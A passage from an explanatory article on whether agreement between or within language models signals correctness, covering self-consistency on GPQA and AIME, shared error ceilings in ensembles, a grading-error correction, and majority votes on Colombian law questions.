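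How much the floor misses depends on the models. With the tendency to say yes removed, it accounted for 30% to 78% of the false claims that both text outputs accepted, depending on the dataset. For probes, it accounted for 5% to 77%. A model that rarely contradicts itself has a low floor even if it is often wrong, so training two models to be consistent could lower the floor without removing any of their shared mistakes. The guarantee also fails if both claims in a badly written pair are true.

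The hospital could look for the remaining errors by reviewing the agreed claims about which the less confident model is least sure. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, 10% of all agreed claims were false, compared with 23% of the tenth that ranked lowest by this measure. A detector trained to find these shared errors from both models' internal activity worked no better than one trained on the better model alone. A probe trained only to tell true claims from false ones did better than either.

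### Asking the same model again

Another common check is to ask one model the same question many times and see how often it gives the same answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested whether this agreement is a good guide to correctness. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course collected 50 answers to each of their assigned questions from models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series, 265,000 in total. Half of the work used GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions with four options. The table shows how often the most common answer to those questions was right.

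| Model | Right on all questions | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Right on those questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 64% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 58% | 59% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 52% |

The largest model's answers matched one another most often, but their agreement was the weakest evidence of correctness. Knowing that at least 80% of its answers matched raised the chance that the answer was right by only four percentage points. Step-by-step reasoning made the smaller model's high-agreement answers more reliable, but its effect on the overall link between agreement and correctness was uncertain.

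Self-agreement tracked correctness better on AIME (rank correlation of 0.31 to 0.59) than on the science questions (0.20 to 0.38). AIME is a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. One would expect this difference if wrong answers scatter more across a thousand options than across four. With four options, a preference for certain letters can also produce agreement. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer had the same content under every ordering only 35% of the time.

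The results also varied between models. In a smaller test on the science questions, the rank correlation for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 0.74, and 80% of its high-agreement answers were right. For the larger Claude Opus 4.7, the correlation was 0.44, and 64% of its high-agreement answers were right. A hospital therefore has to measure how well self-agreement predicts correct answers for its own model and questions.

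A different company's model didn't reliably expose the repeated errors. GPT-4.1 chose the same wrong answer as Claude Haiku 4.5 on 10 of the 15 questions they both got wrong, as Sonnet on 10 of 14, and as Opus on 6 of 12. These rates are about twice what Ding expected from each model's general preferences among the options, though the result for Opus could be due to chance.

Self-agreement is more useful for deciding how many answers to sample. In a simulation, stopping as soon as a consensus formed reduced the average number of answers from 50 to about 20 without increasing errors. Further sampling usually doesn't change a wrong consensus, so the other 30 answers would have required more computation without correcting it.

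### Questions that every model misses

A system that always returns an answer from one of its models is wrong whenever all of them are wrong, so its accuracy is at most 1 − β, where β is the share of questions that every model misses. Josef Chen's *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) points out that the correlations between pairs of models do not determine this ceiling. Suppose two groups of three models each answer 100 yes/no questions. In both groups, every model is wrong on ten questions, and any two models are both wrong on two. In the first group, all three models miss the same two questions, so the ceiling is 98%. In the second, each pair misses a different two questions, so all three are never wrong together and the ceiling is 100%.

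| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that all three miss | 2 | 0 |
| Questions that exactly two miss | 0 | 6 |
| Questions that exactly one misses | 24 | 18 |
| Accuracy if the system always picks a right answer when there is one | 98% | 100% |
| Accuracy of a majority vote | 98% | 94% |

Every pair of models has the same error correlation, 0.11, but the groups have different ceilings. The group with the higher ceiling does worse in a vote, so a high ceiling doesn't show that voting will work. That group's joint errors are spread over more questions, and two wrong models are enough to outvote a right one.

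Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers. The first version of the paper, in June 2026, reported that every model failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics questions (5.2%). In September, Chen published a correction, *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (2026). An audit had found that 16 of the 17 were grading errors and the other was an answer that had been cut off. One reference answer, for instance, was written as "864 inches²" in a form that no response could match. After the audit, at least one model had answered each question correctly. The same was true of the harder mathematics, science and competitive programming questions.

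A faulty answer key thus looked the same as a blind spot shared by 67 models, and someone had to read the questions to tell them apart. Other measurements of shared error may be too high for the same reason. Ding notes that some of the science questions appear to be ambiguous or to have the wrong answer in the key.

The corrected ceiling on the mathematics questions is close to 100%, but the best single model already scored 98.8%, so perfect selection among all 67 models would have gained only 1.2 percentage points. Where a larger gain is possible, the difficulty is knowing which model to believe on each question.

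### When several models beat one

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 lawyer-reviewed multiple-choice questions. A vote among all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but when models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the vote often went to a shared mistake.

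There were only five questions that no model answered correctly, and some of those were unfair. For example, one depended on a document the models had not received, and Manrique and colleagues call another ambiguous.

The vote lost partly because the models were unequal. The weakest was right only 57.7% of the time, but its vote counted as much as Gemini's. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models and did well against their average accuracy of about 75%. Kohli's panel also beat its average member, 72.0% to 67.5%, but it only matched the best judge on that test and lost to the best judge on three others. As with the coding agents' programs, a vote is therefore sensible for someone who cannot tell which model is best, but the top performer is usually the better choice for someone who has tested the models on similar questions.

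Combining models can beat the best one if they are about equally accurate. In the June version of Chen's paper, majority votes among three models of unequal accuracy scored about ten percentage points below the best of the three on hard questions. Chen then compared six models, whose accuracy ranged from 74% to 86.5%, with repeated answers from the best one. The error correlation was 0.80 among the repeated answers and 0.42 among the different models. With three answers on each side, the mixed group scored 2.7 points higher on average and won in all 60 splits of the data. On the mathematics questions, where the different models' errors were more correlated, the advantage was 2.0 points and could have been chance. These figures predate the audit, but a question on which no answer can be marked correct lowers both sides' scores equally.

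A second model can also help as a teacher. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones that had already been trained on the task, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. This raised the larger models' average accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%, compared with 79.2% for the smaller models. The gains were largest on tasks where the two models had made different mistakes. The larger models trained on the smaller models' answers were also right on 42% of the questions that the smaller model got right but a version of the larger model trained on the correct answers got wrong, so they had learned something from the smaller model that they would not otherwise have known.

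Agreement can also save money by showing when a cheap model is good enough. Chen tested a system that drew five answers from GPT-5 nano and used their agreement to decide when to send a question to the more accurate and more expensive Claude Opus 4.8. The system was right about 11 percentage points more often than one that spent the same amount but chose between the models at random. This works only if the expensive model is better on the questions it receives. Ding tried a similar system with GPT-4.1 as the last resort, and the system was right at most 36% of the time, while GPT-4.1 mini alone was right 40% of the time.

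Using several models helps most when the system can identify a right answer without relying on a vote. On the legal questions, a perfect selector would have raised accuracy from 84.3% to 98.4%, but no program can check most legal answers. For a mathematical theorem with a correct formal statement, a sound proof checker can verify each proposed proof. If one of 15 models finds a valid proof, the system can use it even if the other 14 all make the same mistake.
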